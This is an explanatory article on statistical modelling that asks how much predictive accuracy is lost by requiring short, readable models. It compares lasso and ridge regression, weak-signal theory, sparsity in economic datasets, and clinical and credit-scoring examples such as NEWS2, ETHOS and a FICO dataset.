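# Does requiring short, human-readable explanations make predictions worse?

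## What sparse, readable and accurate mean here

Statistical models use measurements to make predictions. For example, a model might use pulse and blood pressure to predict the risk of death, or a genome to predict height. Some models are short enough to check by hand. Others combine thousands or millions of measurements, and no one can follow the whole calculation. People who must act on a prediction often want a short model, and statisticians have argued for decades about what they give up by using one. The question is how much accuracy a model loses when its makers have to explain it in a few named factors, especially when there are thousands or millions to choose from.

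The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), for example, gives nurses a seven-item score for spotting hospital patients who are getting worse. Six bedside measurements (breathing rate, blood oxygen, blood pressure, pulse, alertness and temperature) earn more points the further they are from normal, and a patient who needs extra oxygen gets two more points. On the college's chart *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), a breathing rate of 22 a minute earns two points, a pulse of 115 earns two points and a temperature of 38.5 °C earns one. The total of five triggers an urgent review, and anyone can see from the sum which measurements led to it.

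*Foundation Model of Electronic Medical Records for Adaptive Risk Estimation* (Renc, Grzeszczyk and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, describes ETHOS, a model that reads a patient's record as a string of coded events, such as diagnoses, drugs, laboratory results and earlier admissions, and simulates how the string might continue. The median patient's string is 323 codes long. If 20 of 100 simulated futures end in death, the estimated risk of death is 20%. The team tested ETHOS and NEWS2 on emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The task was to predict at triage who would die or enter intensive care within 12 hours. Given one random patient who did and one who did not, ETHOS assigned the higher risk to the first patient 93.7% of the time, compared with 62.1% for NEWS2.

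Not all of that gap is due to brevity. Experts set the points in NEWS2 by judgement, for use on any ward, and the score ignores the patient's history. In the same comparison, AutoScore, a method that builds short points scores from a hospital's own data, reached 85.7%, which closes about three quarters of the gap. The *accuracy loss* from brevity is the drop in performance on new data that comes from requiring a short model, measured against the best model without that requirement.

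### Predictors, observations and new data

Here *p* is the number of candidate predictors, the measurements a model may use, and *n* is the number of observations it learns from. NEWS2 has seven predictors. *Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression for Biobank-Scale High-Dimensional Omics Data* (Richland, Kiiskinen and colleagues, 2025) uses more than a million genetic variants from hundreds of thousands of people, so *p* exceeds *n*. When that happens, a linear model can usually match every outcome in its training data exactly, even if the predictors are pure noise, because it has more weights to adjust than outcomes to match. A good fit to the training data then doesn't show that the model predicts well, so accuracy has to mean performance on new data, cases that weren't used to fit the model.

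For outcomes on a scale, such as height or a stock's return, the usual measure is R²:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the outcome for case *i*, $\hat y_i$ is the prediction and $\bar y$ is the average outcome. R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions account for. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means guessing the average for every case would do as well. R² can drop below zero on new data, and often does for models that have fitted noise.

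For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers mostly report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), the ranking figure given above for ETHOS and NEWS2. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Because it measures only ranking, a model can have a high AUC even if all its predicted risks are too high. The AUC also depends heavily on who the patients are, so only AUCs from the same cases can be fairly compared. The original NEWS, which is similar to NEWS2, had an AUC of 0.638 in the Boston emergency department. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.766 for the original NEWS over 1.77 million hospital admissions, compared with 0.834 for the researchers' own model, which uses 97 predictors. *Early Warning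 Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.829 for the original NEWS at a third group of hospitals.

### How the lasso deletes predictors and ridge keeps them

A linear model gives each predictor a weight, multiplies and adds up. Let *y* be the list of outcomes, *X* the table of predictors with *n* rows and *p* columns, and *β* the list of weights. Ordinary regression picks the weights that make the squared error as small as possible. Two common variants add a penalty on large weights. The lasso minimizes

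$$\frac{1}{2n}\lVert y - X\beta\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{p} |\beta_j|$$

and ridge regression minimizes

$$\frac{1}{2n}\lVert y - X\beta\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{p} \beta_j^2$$

where *λ* sets how much the penalty counts. The formulas differ only in taking the absolute value or the square, but the results look very different, because of how the two penalties behave near zero. Under ridge, cutting a weight from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers the penalty by 0.0003*λ*, and cutting it from 0.01 to nothing lowers it by only 0.0001*λ*. The saving fades as the weight gets small, so the slightest gain in fit is enough to keep the weight above zero. Under the lasso each of those cuts saves the same 0.01*λ*. If a predictor improves the fit by less than that, its best weight is exactly zero and it drops out.

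When predictors are uncorrelated and on a common scale, ridge shrinks every ordinary-regression weight by the same factor, as *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012) explains. The lasso instead subtracts a fixed amount from the size of each weight and sets any weight smaller than that amount to zero. For *λ* = 0.5, ordinary weights of 3, 0.8 and 0.3 become 1.5, 0.4 and 0.15 under ridge, and 2.5, 0.3 and 0 under the lasso. Raising *λ* brings the ridge weights closer to zero but never makes them exactly zero, and *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008) concludes that ridge never really excludes a variable.

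A *sparse* model gives most candidate predictors a weight of exactly zero, while a *dense* model gives some weight to all or most of them. A weak signal is a predictor whose true effect is too small to tell from noise in the available data. Ridge gives every weak signal a small weight, and the lasso sets most of those weights to zero.

### A sparse model can still be unreadable

*Scalable Ultra-High-Dimensional Quantile Regression with Genomic Applications* (2026) applied lasso penalties to 737,401 genetic variants to predict the range in which a person's height would fall. The fitted models kept roughly 18,000 to 22,000 variants and gave the rest, about 97%, a weight of exactly zero. These models are sparse, but even the shortest list of variants would fill about 360 pages at fifty variants per page.

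*Readable* is a much stricter term. A readable explanation is one that a person can take in whole, which in practice means about ten named factors or fewer. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses a related term, "simulatable", for a model that a person can inspect all at once and use to work out the answer for a given case. NEWS2 passes that test and the height models fail it, although both only do addition. The survey *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) cites the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's remark that a linear model with very many predictors is no more interpretable in itself than a compact neural network.

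Analysts using the lasso normally try a range of values for *λ* and keep the one that predicts best on held-out cases, so the number of predictors left in the model is chosen for accuracy, not to reach a target such as ten. If the lasso beats ridge on a dataset, that is evidence for sparsity there, but it doesn't show how cutting the list from 18,000 predictors to ten would affect accuracy.

The direct way to limit a model to ten predictors is to penalize or cap the number of nonzero weights. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) calls this best-subset regression and presents it alongside the lasso and ridge. But there are about 3 × 10⁵³ ways to choose ten predictors from a million, and *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error* (2026) calls the classical selection procedures computationally infeasible at such sizes. The lasso is appealing partly because a computer can solve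 it quickly.

### Short models, after-the-fact explanations and stated reasons

People who ask for a short explanation of a prediction may want different things. They may want the model itself to be short, like NEWS2, which uses only seven items. They may accept an after-the-fact explanation, which is produced separately and leaves the model unchanged. ETHOS comes with a tool that traces how the risk estimate changed as each event entered the record, so a doctor can see, for instance, that the insertion of a breathing tube raised the estimated risk of intensive care. Or they may want the model to generate a written explanation, as a chatbot does when a user asks why it ranked one job applicant above another.

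Only the demand for a short model directly restricts the prediction. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) make the same distinction in *Interpretable machine learning*. Building a model in an understandable form leaves fewer models to choose from, which can lower predictive accuracy. Analysing a finished model does not change its predictions, so ETHOS ranks patients equally well whether or not a doctor opens the explanation. Stated reasons are additional output, and asking for them does not stop a model from using everything else it has, although reasons that a language model writes before its answer can influence that answer. The concern with both stated reasons and explanations of a finished model is fidelity, or how closely they match what the model computed.

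Requiring after-the-fact explanations can still limit which models developers may use. Suppose a regulator rejects every model whose decisions a ten-factor summary cannot closely reproduce. The summary still comes after the fact, but developers may now use only models that can be summarized well, and some accurate models will be rejected. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) uses almost the same example to make this point.

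### Learning from a restricted set of models

Dziugaite and her co-authors model the requirement that a learner choose an interpretable model, without defining interpretability itself. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be all the models the learner could choose and $\mathcal{H}_I$ the ones somebody has judged interpretable, such as decision trees up to a certain depth or linear models with at most ten nonzero weights. The unrestricted learner picks the model in $\mathcal{H}$ that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data, and the restricted learner does the same within $\mathcal{H}_I$. What belongs in $\mathcal{H}_I$ may vary with the task and the audience, but it must not depend on the training data. Each model is judged as a whole to be either interpretable or not, so the analysis does not cover a model that is opaque overall but easy to explain for one particular patient.

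Write *R*(*h*) for the probability that model *h* misclassifies a new case, and $\hat h$ for the model that the learner ends up with. Its error splits into two parts:

$$R(\hat h) = \underbrace{\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R(h)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{R(\hat h) - \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R(h)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

Approximation error is the error of the best model in the set. Estimation error is the additional error from failing to find that model with the available data. Some texts, including *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), first subtract the error that even an ideal predictor would make, which doesn't change the comparison between two sets. Approximation and estimation error resemble bias and variance, though *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) cautions that they are not quite the same.

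Restricting the set can never reduce approximation error, since the best of a part cannot beat the best of the whole. It tends to reduce estimation error, because a smaller set offers fewer models that fit the training data by luck. The accuracy cost is the rise in the one minus the fall in the other, and it can take either sign. Invented figures make this concrete:

| Training data | Error with all models (approximation + estimation) | Error with short models only | Effect of the restriction |
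|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 10% + 8% = 18% | 13% + 1% = 14% | Helps |
| Moderate | 10% + 3.5% = 13.5% | 13% + 0.5% = 13.5% | None |
| Plenty | 10% + 0.5% = 10.5% | 13% + 0.1% = 13.1% | Hurts |

As the data grow, the same short models go from improving predictions to worsening them, even though the underlying problem is the same. With plenty of data, the restriction is harmless only if $\mathcal{H}_I$ contains a model about as good as the best in $\mathcal{H}$. Those who expect short models to be just as accurate think this is common, because the Rashomon set (all the models in a class that predict about as well as the best one) is often large enough to include a short one.

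Longer models sometimes predict deterioration in hospital patients better than short scores do, and sometimes worse. Joshi, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, used records of 32,787 patients in Wigan, England, for training. Logistic regression and two methods that combine many decision trees all did worse than NEWS2. The team then tried a Cox model, which estimates how risk changes over time, and gave it laboratory results, frailty, recent trends and the NEWS2 score itself. At its highest alert level, 60% of its alarms were correct, compared with 16% for NEWS2 at the emergency threshold of seven. In the comparison by Edelson and colleagues, the original NEWS did worse than eCARTv5 (0.895) but better than the Epic Deterioration Index (0.808), a widely available commercial AI score. These comparisons don't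 isolate the effect of brevity, because the models also differ in their inputs and in where they were trained.

How much data counts as plenty depends on how flexible the set of models is. Learning theorists measure flexibility by the VC dimension *d*, the largest number of cases that the models in a set can label in every possible way. The standard bound on estimation error is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, where *n* is the number of training cases. Linear classifiers on *p* predictors have *d* = *p* + 1, and limiting them to ten nonzero weights reduces *d* to the order of 10 log *p*. With a million predictors and 300,000 people, ignoring constants, the bound for ten-predictor models is between 0.02 and 0.03. For the set of all linear models it is above 1, which is useless because no error rate exceeds 1.

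That is a strong argument for short models when data are scarce, but it rests on a worst case. A simple set is necessary for a guarantee that holds whatever the data look like, but *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that a complex set may still predict well on the data that actually occur. Overparameterized models, which have more adjustable parameters than training observations, sometimes do this. If a large set contains a nearly perfect model, Dziugaite and her co-authors note, its estimation error may shrink like *d*/*n* instead of the slower $\sqrt{d/n}$. With 10,000 cases, a large set with *d* = 100 then has an estimation error of the order of 0.01, compared with 0.05 for a small set with *d* = 25 and no such model.

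Approximation error does not always shrink to zero as explanations get longer. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (2024) studies how closely a target can be approximated by combining simple rules from a fixed class of finite VC dimension. Exactly one of three things is true: no combination gets arbitrarily close; combinations get arbitrarily close, but there is no general limit on the size needed for a given accuracy; or some fixed size is enough for every accuracy. Even in the third case, that fixed size may be far more than ten.

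Finally, a good readable model may exist but be too hard to find. Dziugaite and her co-authors give an example from logic, rules of the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of yes-or-no conditions that must all hold. A person can read such a rule, but no efficient algorithm can learn these rules in that form unless a widely held conjecture of complexity theory is false. Multiplying the rule out gives a long list of clauses of the form "u or v or w", all of which must hold. An algorithm can learn that version efficiently, but the list may be too long for a person to read, since 20 yes-or-no measurements already allow 64,000 possible clauses. Both versions give the same answers, so their approximation error is identical. Any accuracy lost by insisting on the readable form comes from the search alone, and on small problems a computer can avoid the loss by trying every rule.

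## The view that short explanations lose accuracy because many weak signals matter

Some outcomes, such as a country's growth or a stock's return, may depend on hundreds of influences, each too small to notice. People who expect short explanations to lose accuracy argue that a model can use these influences without anyone knowing which they are. When a model adds up many slightly informative measurements, the signal grows faster than the noise. A list of ten factors leaves out most of that signal, even if every factor on it is a good predictor.

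In *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, the statistician Bradley Efron (2019) makes the argument with microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. He compares predicting who is sick with attribution, which means working out which genes matter. If 10,000 genes have nothing to do with a disease, then, ignoring constants, prediction needs about 100 informative genes (the square root of 10,000), whereas attribution needs on the order of 10,000. Efron says prediction is easier because it can accumulate "weak learners".

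### A thousand weak predictors

An invented example can show how much accuracy is lost by leaving out weak signals. In it, 1,000 uncorrelated predictors together explain half the variance in an outcome, so the best possible R² is 0.5 and each predictor explains 0.05% on average. The outcome and each predictor have a variance of 1, and the true weights are normally distributed around zero with a variance of 0.0005. The model is trained on 1,000 cases.

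The analyst first estimates each weight from its predictor alone. Each estimate equals the true weight plus an error with a variance of about 1/*n* = 0.001, because everything else that affects the outcome acts as noise. A typical error is therefore 0.032, which is larger than the typical true weight of 0.022.

Next, the analyst multiplies every estimate by the same factor *c* and uses all of them to predict new cases. Let *S* be the total signal, 0.5, and *N* the total estimation noise, 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. On average,

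$$R^2(c) = 2cS - c^2(S+N) = c - 1.5c^2$$

With no shrinkage (*c* = 1), R² is −0.5, which is much worse than guessing the average every time. The best shrinkage factor is *S*/(*S* + *N*) = 1/3, which gives an R² of 0.333 − 0.167 = 0.167. Ridge does slightly better because it fits all the weights jointly. A formula in *Can Machines Learn Weak Signals?* (Shen and Xiu, 2025) gives about 0.19.

Now suppose the analyst may keep only the ten predictors with the largest estimates. If a predictor's estimate is *b*, its true weight averages *b*/3, and giving it a weight *w* adds 2*w*(*b*/3) − *w*² to R². The best choice, *w* = *b*/3, adds *b*²/9. The estimates have a variance of 0.0015, and the top 1% of a bell curve has an average square of about 8.45 times the variance, here 0.0127. Ten predictors therefore add 10 × 0.0127/9 = 0.014. A longer list does better, but slowly:

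| Predictors kept | R² on new data |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 0.073 |
| 500 | 0.155 |
| 1,000 | 0.167 |

Better information about which predictors to keep would not help much. Even if the ten largest true weights were known exactly, those ten predictors would explain only 10 × 8.45 × 0.0005 = 0.042 of the variance. If all thousand weights were the same size, any ten could explain at most 0.005.

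The result reverses when the sample size and total signal are the same but all the signal comes from ten predictors that explain 5% each. Each of the ten true weights is 0.224, seven times the typical error, and the largest estimate among the 990 useless predictors is likely to be only about 0.11, so the analyst finds all ten. Their estimation noise is 10 × 0.001 = 0.01, which makes R² 0.49. Shrinking all thousand estimates by the same factor still gives 0.167, because *S* and *N* haven't changed. Compared with shrinking, keeping ten predictors lowers R² by 0.15 in the first case and raises it by 0.32 in the second.

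### Economic data rarely single out a few predictors

Most methods can't tell an analyst which of these cases a dataset resembles, because they assume an answer. The lasso looks for a short list and ridge assumes there isn't one. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, used a Bayesian model that allows both. Such a model starts from a prior, a probability distribution over what the weights might be, and the data turn it into an updated distribution, the posterior. Their "spike-and-slab" prior for each weight is

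$$\beta_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } 1-q \\ \text{a draw from } N(0, \sigma^2\gamma^2) & \text{with probability } q \end{cases}$$

Here *q* is the chance that a predictor enters the model, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $\gamma^2$ sets how large the nonzero weights tend to be. A low *q* makes the model sparse, *q* = 1 gives ridge regression, and a small $\gamma^2$ shrinks the weights heavily. The economists treated every value of *q* between 0 and 1 as equally plausible beforehand, and did the same for the share of variation that the predictors explain. A fair test has to let the model shrink weights, because otherwise deleting predictors would be the only way to avoid fitting noise, and the model would look sparse almost automatically.

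They applied the model to six well-known datasets:

| Outcome | Candidate predictors | Observations | Share of predictors favoured by the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly growth of US industrial production | 130 | 659 | About 23% |
| Economic growth of countries, 1960–85 | 60 | 90 | All |
| US stock market return above Treasury bills | 16 | 68 | Slight preference for all |
| Returns of individual US stocks | 144 | About 1.4 million | Intermediate |
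| Murder rates in US states | 284 | 576 | Very few |
| US court rulings on government takings of property | 138 | 312 | All |

The murder data are the only ones that support a short list of predictors. One predictor, squared income, enters the model in 65% of draws from the posterior, and the next most frequent enters in about 10%. For industrial production, the posterior spreads over many different sets of predictors instead of concentrating on one list of 30 (23% of 130). It doesn't consistently exclude any predictor, perhaps because many carry overlapping information. Clearer patterns appeared when the economists looked only at very low values of *q*. Researchers who insist on a small model from the start would therefore see more sparsity than the data justify, which Giannone and colleagues call an "illusion of sparsity".

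They also tested forecasts on data that the models hadn't seen. An average over all the models, weighted by posterior probability, was more accurate than an average over models with at most five or ten predictors, except for murder rates. For the stock market return, model size made little difference. The single best model with at most five or ten predictors, which is the kind a readable explanation calls for, was usually even less accurate. Versions of the lasso and other selection methods beat the full average in only a few cases, and only slightly.

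The economists also tested their method on artificial data with 100 predictors and 200 observations, because a method that shrinks coefficients so freely might find that many predictors matter even when few do. It generally recovered the true share of useful predictors. When the predictors together explained only 5% of the outcome, it tended to find too few of them, an error that works against the paper's conclusion. The lasso kept far too few predictors when all 100 mattered.

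Research on asset pricing has since found that favouring small models has a similar drawback. Models in that field typically use about five risk factors. *The Co-Pricing Factor Zoo* (2026) compares a prior that favours no particular number of factors with one that has a mean of five and puts most of its weight on models with zero to ten. The second prior worsened performance, but the resulting model still outperformed existing alternatives.

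Fava and Lopes (2020), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, argue that the spike-and-slab prior is partly why so many predictors appear to matter. They reran the analysis on five of the six datasets after adding two columns of random numbers to each. The model included the random columns in 71% and 48% of draws for the stock market return, and in 56% and 55% for countries' growth. In the other three datasets the figure never rose much above 21%. They then replaced the prior's bell curve for nonzero weights with a distribution that makes very large weights more likely. With the most extreme version, only 7 of the 130 predictors of industrial production entered the model more than half the time. For the court rulings, the number fell from 106 to 30.

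These results undermine confident claims that economic outcomes depend on most of the predictors. They do less to undermine the claim that short explanations lose accuracy, because none of the three experiments by Fava and Lopes tests forecasts on new data, and a random column with a weight near zero hardly changes a forecast. In the stock market data, 68 yearly observations barely moved the posterior away from the prior, so including a useless column about half the time mostly reflects a lack of evidence.

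### Why ridge can use weak signals and the lasso cannot

Shen and Xiu instead attribute the lasso's poor results mainly to weak signals, whether there are many or few. Weak signals are common in economics. Shen and Xiu collected more than 20,000 R² values from papers published in 2022. A quarter of the values from five economics journals were below 9.7%, and a quarter of those from three finance journals were below 5.8%. Journals probably favour stronger results, so these figures may be too high.

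In their model the number of predictors grows at least in proportion to the number of observations, while the total signal shrinks slowly towards zero. The fraction of predictors that matter can be large or small. The benchmark is the zero forecast, which ignores every predictor. In the limit, the ratio between its error and the smallest achievable error approaches 1, and well-tuned ridge and lasso look just as good. To separate them, Shen and Xiu magnify the remaining difference between a method's error and that of the zero forecast. With all the constants in their formula set to 1, ridge gives

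$$\Delta(\lambda) = \frac{1}{\lambda^2} - \frac{2}{\lambda}$$

where *λ* is the ridge penalty, rescaled for the strength of the signal, and a negative *Δ* means that ridge wins. The first term is the noise that ridge lets in and the second is the signal it picks up. Below *λ* = 0.5 the noise dominates and ridge does worse than the zero forecast. It does best at *λ* = 1, where *Δ* = −1. With larger penalties ridge approaches the zero forecast, but stays slightly better all the way. For the lasso, *Δ* is positive at every penalty and falls to zero only as the penalty becomes large enough to delete everything.

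The thousand-predictor example helps show why. Suppose the predictors together explain 5% of the outcome instead of 50%. The best shrinkage factor is now 0.05/1.05, or 0.048, because about 95% of the variance of the estimates is noise. Multiplying every estimate by that factor gives an R² of 0.05 × 0.048 = 0.0024, which is tiny but positive. The lasso instead subtracts the same amount, *t*, from the size of every estimate it keeps. By the rule for *w* above, keeping a predictor improves predictions only if its weight is less than twice the ideal one. For a positive estimate *b*, the ideal weight is 0.048*b*, so *b* − *t* has to be below 0.095*b*, which holds only when *b* is between *t* and about 1.1*t*. The lasso gives larger estimates so much weight that keeping them makes predictions worse. This harm outweighs the benefit of keeping the others until *t* is so high that the lasso drops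 practically every predictor.

With the original R² of 0.5, the helpful range runs from *t* to 3*t*. The lasso's best result is about 0.09, using roughly 290 predictors. That beats the zero forecast but is about half of what ridge achieves, and the list of predictors is still far too long to be readable.

Simulations with 300 predictors and 500 observations match the theory. When one predictor in five mattered and R² was 5%, ridge beat the zero forecast in more than three quarters of runs, while the median lasso run only matched it. When R² was 50%, both methods beat the zero forecast and the lasso did better than ridge. Two ways of combining decision trees differed similarly at an R² of 5%. Random forests, which average many trees and here used all 300 predictors, detected the weak signals. Boosted trees, which add trees one at a time to correct earlier errors and here used 28 predictors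 on average, had difficulty detecting them.

Shen and Xiu then reused five of the datasets from Giannone and colleagues, updating them where they could. For individual stocks, they switched to a different dataset with 920 predictors. The table gives R² on new data, in percent, relative to a simple benchmark. For two outcomes, they also used a stricter benchmark that already includes some obvious predictors.

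| Outcome | Ridge | Lasso | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 15.29 | 15.40 | 25.04 | 16.44 |
| Industrial production, stricter benchmark | 3.49 | 3.69 | 9.08 | 1.11 |
| Growth of countries | 6.58 | −14.58 | 9.03 | 1.28 |
| Stock market return | 0.80 | −12.19 | 1.30 | −14.21 |
| Individual stocks | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.30 |
| Murder rates | 0.48 | −1.01 | −1.75 | −5.07 |
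| Court rulings | 26.27 | 20.37 | 27.69 | 16.44 |
| Court rulings, stricter benchmark | 1.89 | −3.43 | 2.86 | −6.45 |

Ridge beats the lasso for every outcome except industrial production, where the lasso is slightly ahead, and random forests beat boosted trees for every outcome. Some of these gaps are unreliable. The lasso scores −14.58 on countries' growth, but −0.56 without a handful of extreme samples. Ridge's score of 0.48 on murder rates has a standard deviation of 0.84 across different splits of the data.

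The court rulings also give some support to short explanations. The stricter benchmark contains an intercept and two named predictors, which are whether a circuit had any cases that year and how many appeals decisions on takings it made. Ridge improves on this benchmark by only 1.89%. Many weak signals can matter a lot together and still be of little use in a small sample. Shen and Xiu show that, for uncorrelated predictors, the R² ridge achieves on new data is about (*n*/*p*) times the square of the true R². With as many predictors as observations, a true R² of 5% becomes 0.25%, in line with the 0.0024 above. So a short model can lose little accuracy simply because no method can extract much from the data.

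Later simulations broadly support the case for ridge. *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression* (2026) reports that ridge beat the lasso in every setting considered, including some where the assumed linear model was wrong, with ridge's penalty chosen by cross-validation (testing on held-out cases). *A Simple Approximation to the Distribution of the Ridge Regression Estimator* (2026) compares ridge with ordinary regression, using Shen and Xiu's weak-signal design, and finds that ridge's advantage is greatest when R² is small.

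### A sparse truth and a detectable one

A truth is sparse if most of its weights are zero, and detectable if the nonzero weights stand out from the noise in the available data. The ten predictors that explain 5% each are both sparse and detectable. If they explained only 0.05% each, the truth would be just as sparse, but their weights would be 0.022, smaller than the typical error of 0.032. About 475 of the 990 useless predictors would then have estimates larger than 0.022 by chance, and no method could reliably pick out the right ten.

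Shen and Xiu prove a result for the most extreme case, in which exactly one of *n* measurements contains a signal, and that signal is at most about a fourteenth of the typical size of the largest noise value. For large enough *n*, the probability that no penalty lets the lasso beat the zero forecast is at least $1 - 1/\sqrt{n}$. Ridge beats the zero forecast at some penalty with a probability of at least one half, though an analyst would still have to find that penalty. Ridge can therefore beat the lasso even when only one predictor matters, so a win for ridge doesn't show that many predictors matter.

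A short or empty list from a selection method also doesn't show that few things matter. Giannone and colleagues found that the murder data favour a very small model. Shen and Xiu found that ridge, which put small weights on nearly all the predictors, did slightly better than the benchmark on the same data. They suspect that the signals are weak, and they decline to say whether the truth is sparse or dense. Weak signals could explain the small model, because the method used by Giannone and colleagues also tended to find too few predictors in their simulations when the signal was weak.

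More data can reduce the accuracy lost to a short explanation or increase it, because the two properties respond differently as the data grow. With 50,000 training cases instead of 1,000, the typical error falls to 0.0045, and a predictor that explains 0.05% of the variance has an effect five times that size. If only ten such predictors matter, an analyst can find them, and a ten-factor model predicts about as well as any other. If a thousand matter, as in the first example, shrinking all the estimates gives an R² of 0.48, while the best ten give about 0.04. Keeping only ten therefore lowers R² by 0.44, up from 0.15 with 1,000 cases.

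The answer also depends on what counts as a predictor. For example, if one common factor drives a hundred measurements, a model may need a hundred predictors when each measurement counts as one, but only one when the factor itself can be used as a predictor.

### Sparse methods other than the lasso

These results may reflect a flaw in the lasso rather than a problem with sparse models in general. The penalty that removes weak predictors is also known to shrink the coefficients of the strong ones that remain. A better method might keep the same short list of predictors and give them better weights.

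When the lasso has found useful predictors, correcting their weights can improve its predictions. Liu (2026), in *Prediction Suboptimality of the Lasso in Sparse Linear Regression*, studies a second step that refits only the predictors the lasso kept, with a ridge penalty on moving away from the lasso's weights. Liu proves that the refit predicts better when the lasso's penalty is large compared with the chance correlations between the noise and the selected predictors. This is more likely when noise is low and few predictors have a real effect. If the lasso has removed every predictor, there are no weights to refit and the improvement is exactly zero.

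Other ways of choosing predictors have the same problem. Best-subset regression and stepwise selection, which adds predictors one at a time, don't shrink the weights of the predictors they keep. In simulations with ten candidates, *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings* (2025) finds that the lasso does well when signals are weak, and that these two methods do better as signals get stronger. In the thousand-predictor example, keeping the ten largest estimates gives an R² of 0.014 with shrinkage and −0.042 without it, which suggests why shrinkage matters so much for weak signals.

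The elastic net is a compromise that combines the lasso and ridge penalties. In simulations in *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error*, it came close to ridge's AUC with far fewer predictors, but in one example it still kept 361 predictors. Shen and Xiu say that it too falls short of ridge when signals are weak.

The horseshoe, a Bayesian prior, is a more serious alternative to the lasso. It pulls small weights almost to zero but leaves large ones nearly unchanged, whereas the lasso shrinks large weights too. *Bayesian Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression for Ultra-High-Dimensional Data* (2026) compared the two under the conditions that suit sparse methods best, in a simulation where only a few predictors mattered and their effects were detectable. Both methods found practically all the true predictors, but the horseshoe's prediction error was 0.028, against 0.051 for the lasso. Even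 so, 59% of the predictors that the horseshoe picked were useless, as were 76% of the lasso's.

A Bayesian method can predict better without producing a shorter list of predictors. *Empowering Bayes with sources of uncertainty* (2026) also finds that the horseshoe predicts better than the lasso in every setting it reports, but describes the fitted models as "comparatively dense". The paper's own method, SoU-SGL, reduced the error further in most settings, all of which had at least ten true signals. Xiao (2026), in *Sparse Regression under Correlation and Weak Signals*, compared six methods on up to 100 predictors. The Bayesian methods had an average squared prediction error of 72, compared with 108 to 267 for the others. A spike-and-slab method only tied with the lasso at identifying the right predictors, with both scoring about 0.47 on a scale where 1 means selecting all the true predictors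 and no others.

The horseshoe prior does not make weak signals easy to find either. *Multiple testing with the horseshoe* (2026) uses it to search for ten real signals among 10,000 values and finds that it is somewhat conservative and tends to miss signals of moderate size.

These refinements weaken the case against sparse models in general, because some of the lasso's poor performance is specific to the lasso. But they can't recover the accuracy lost by using only a few predictors. In the thousand-predictor example, ten perfectly chosen and weighted predictors would still reach only 0.042, a quarter of what crude shrinkage achieves with all thousand.

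## The view that simple models are usually as accurate

Ten predictors capture little of the signal in the thousand-predictor example because that example was designed to spread the signal thinly. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that losses like that are rare in practice. In 2019 she urged people who make high-stakes decisions to use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes, which are models too complicated for anyone to follow. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) says that for most tabular problems with noisy outcomes, very sparse models predict about as well as black boxes. Tabular data come in rows and columns, like a spreadsheet of loan applicants. An outcome is noisy if two cases with identical measurements can turn out differently.

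Rudin was replying to the statistician Leo Breiman, who invented random forests. In 2001 he described an "Occam dilemma", in which the most accurate models are complicated and the models people can understand predict less well. Rudin thinks he had weak examples of simple models in mind, namely linear models and the decision trees produced by his program, CART. A linear model must change the predicted risk of reoffending by the same amount for every year of age, whereas the real risk falls and then levels off. CART chooses one split at a time and never checks whether the finished tree is the best of its size. Newer programs search for the best small tree directly, often within minutes.

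For Rudin, a model is simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. That includes points scores, optimized trees and generalized additive models, which add up one curve per feature. She doesn't claim that simple models are usually as accurate for photographs or text, and she accepts that huge neural networks dominate such problems. The label on a photograph of a chair isn't noisy, because the chair is always there. Whether a borrower defaults, however, depends partly on events that haven't happened yet, which no model can predict perfectly.

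Rudin came to this view through work she began in 2007 on New York City's power grid. Her team had to predict which manholes would catch fire or explode, using dispatchers' typed notes and cable records that went back to the 1880s. Boosted trees and other complex methods did no better than logistic regression. Because the engineers could follow the logistic models, they could point out problems in the data, and fixing those problems made the predictions more accurate.

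### One credit dataset, many good models

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the claim with a dataset from FICO, the American credit-scoring company. The dataset contains 23 features of people's credit histories, and the task is to predict who will default on a loan. FICO released the data for a competition in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it, because the organizers assumed that no interpretable model would be as accurate.

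| Model | Accuracy on new cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Sparse additive model with 11 features | 72.4% | 0.791 |
| Decision tree with 7 leaves | About 72% | – |

Most of these gaps are no larger than the variation between test samples, about two percentage points of accuracy. The decision tree does about as well as the neural network, and it has only six splits, so a loan officer could apply it by hand.

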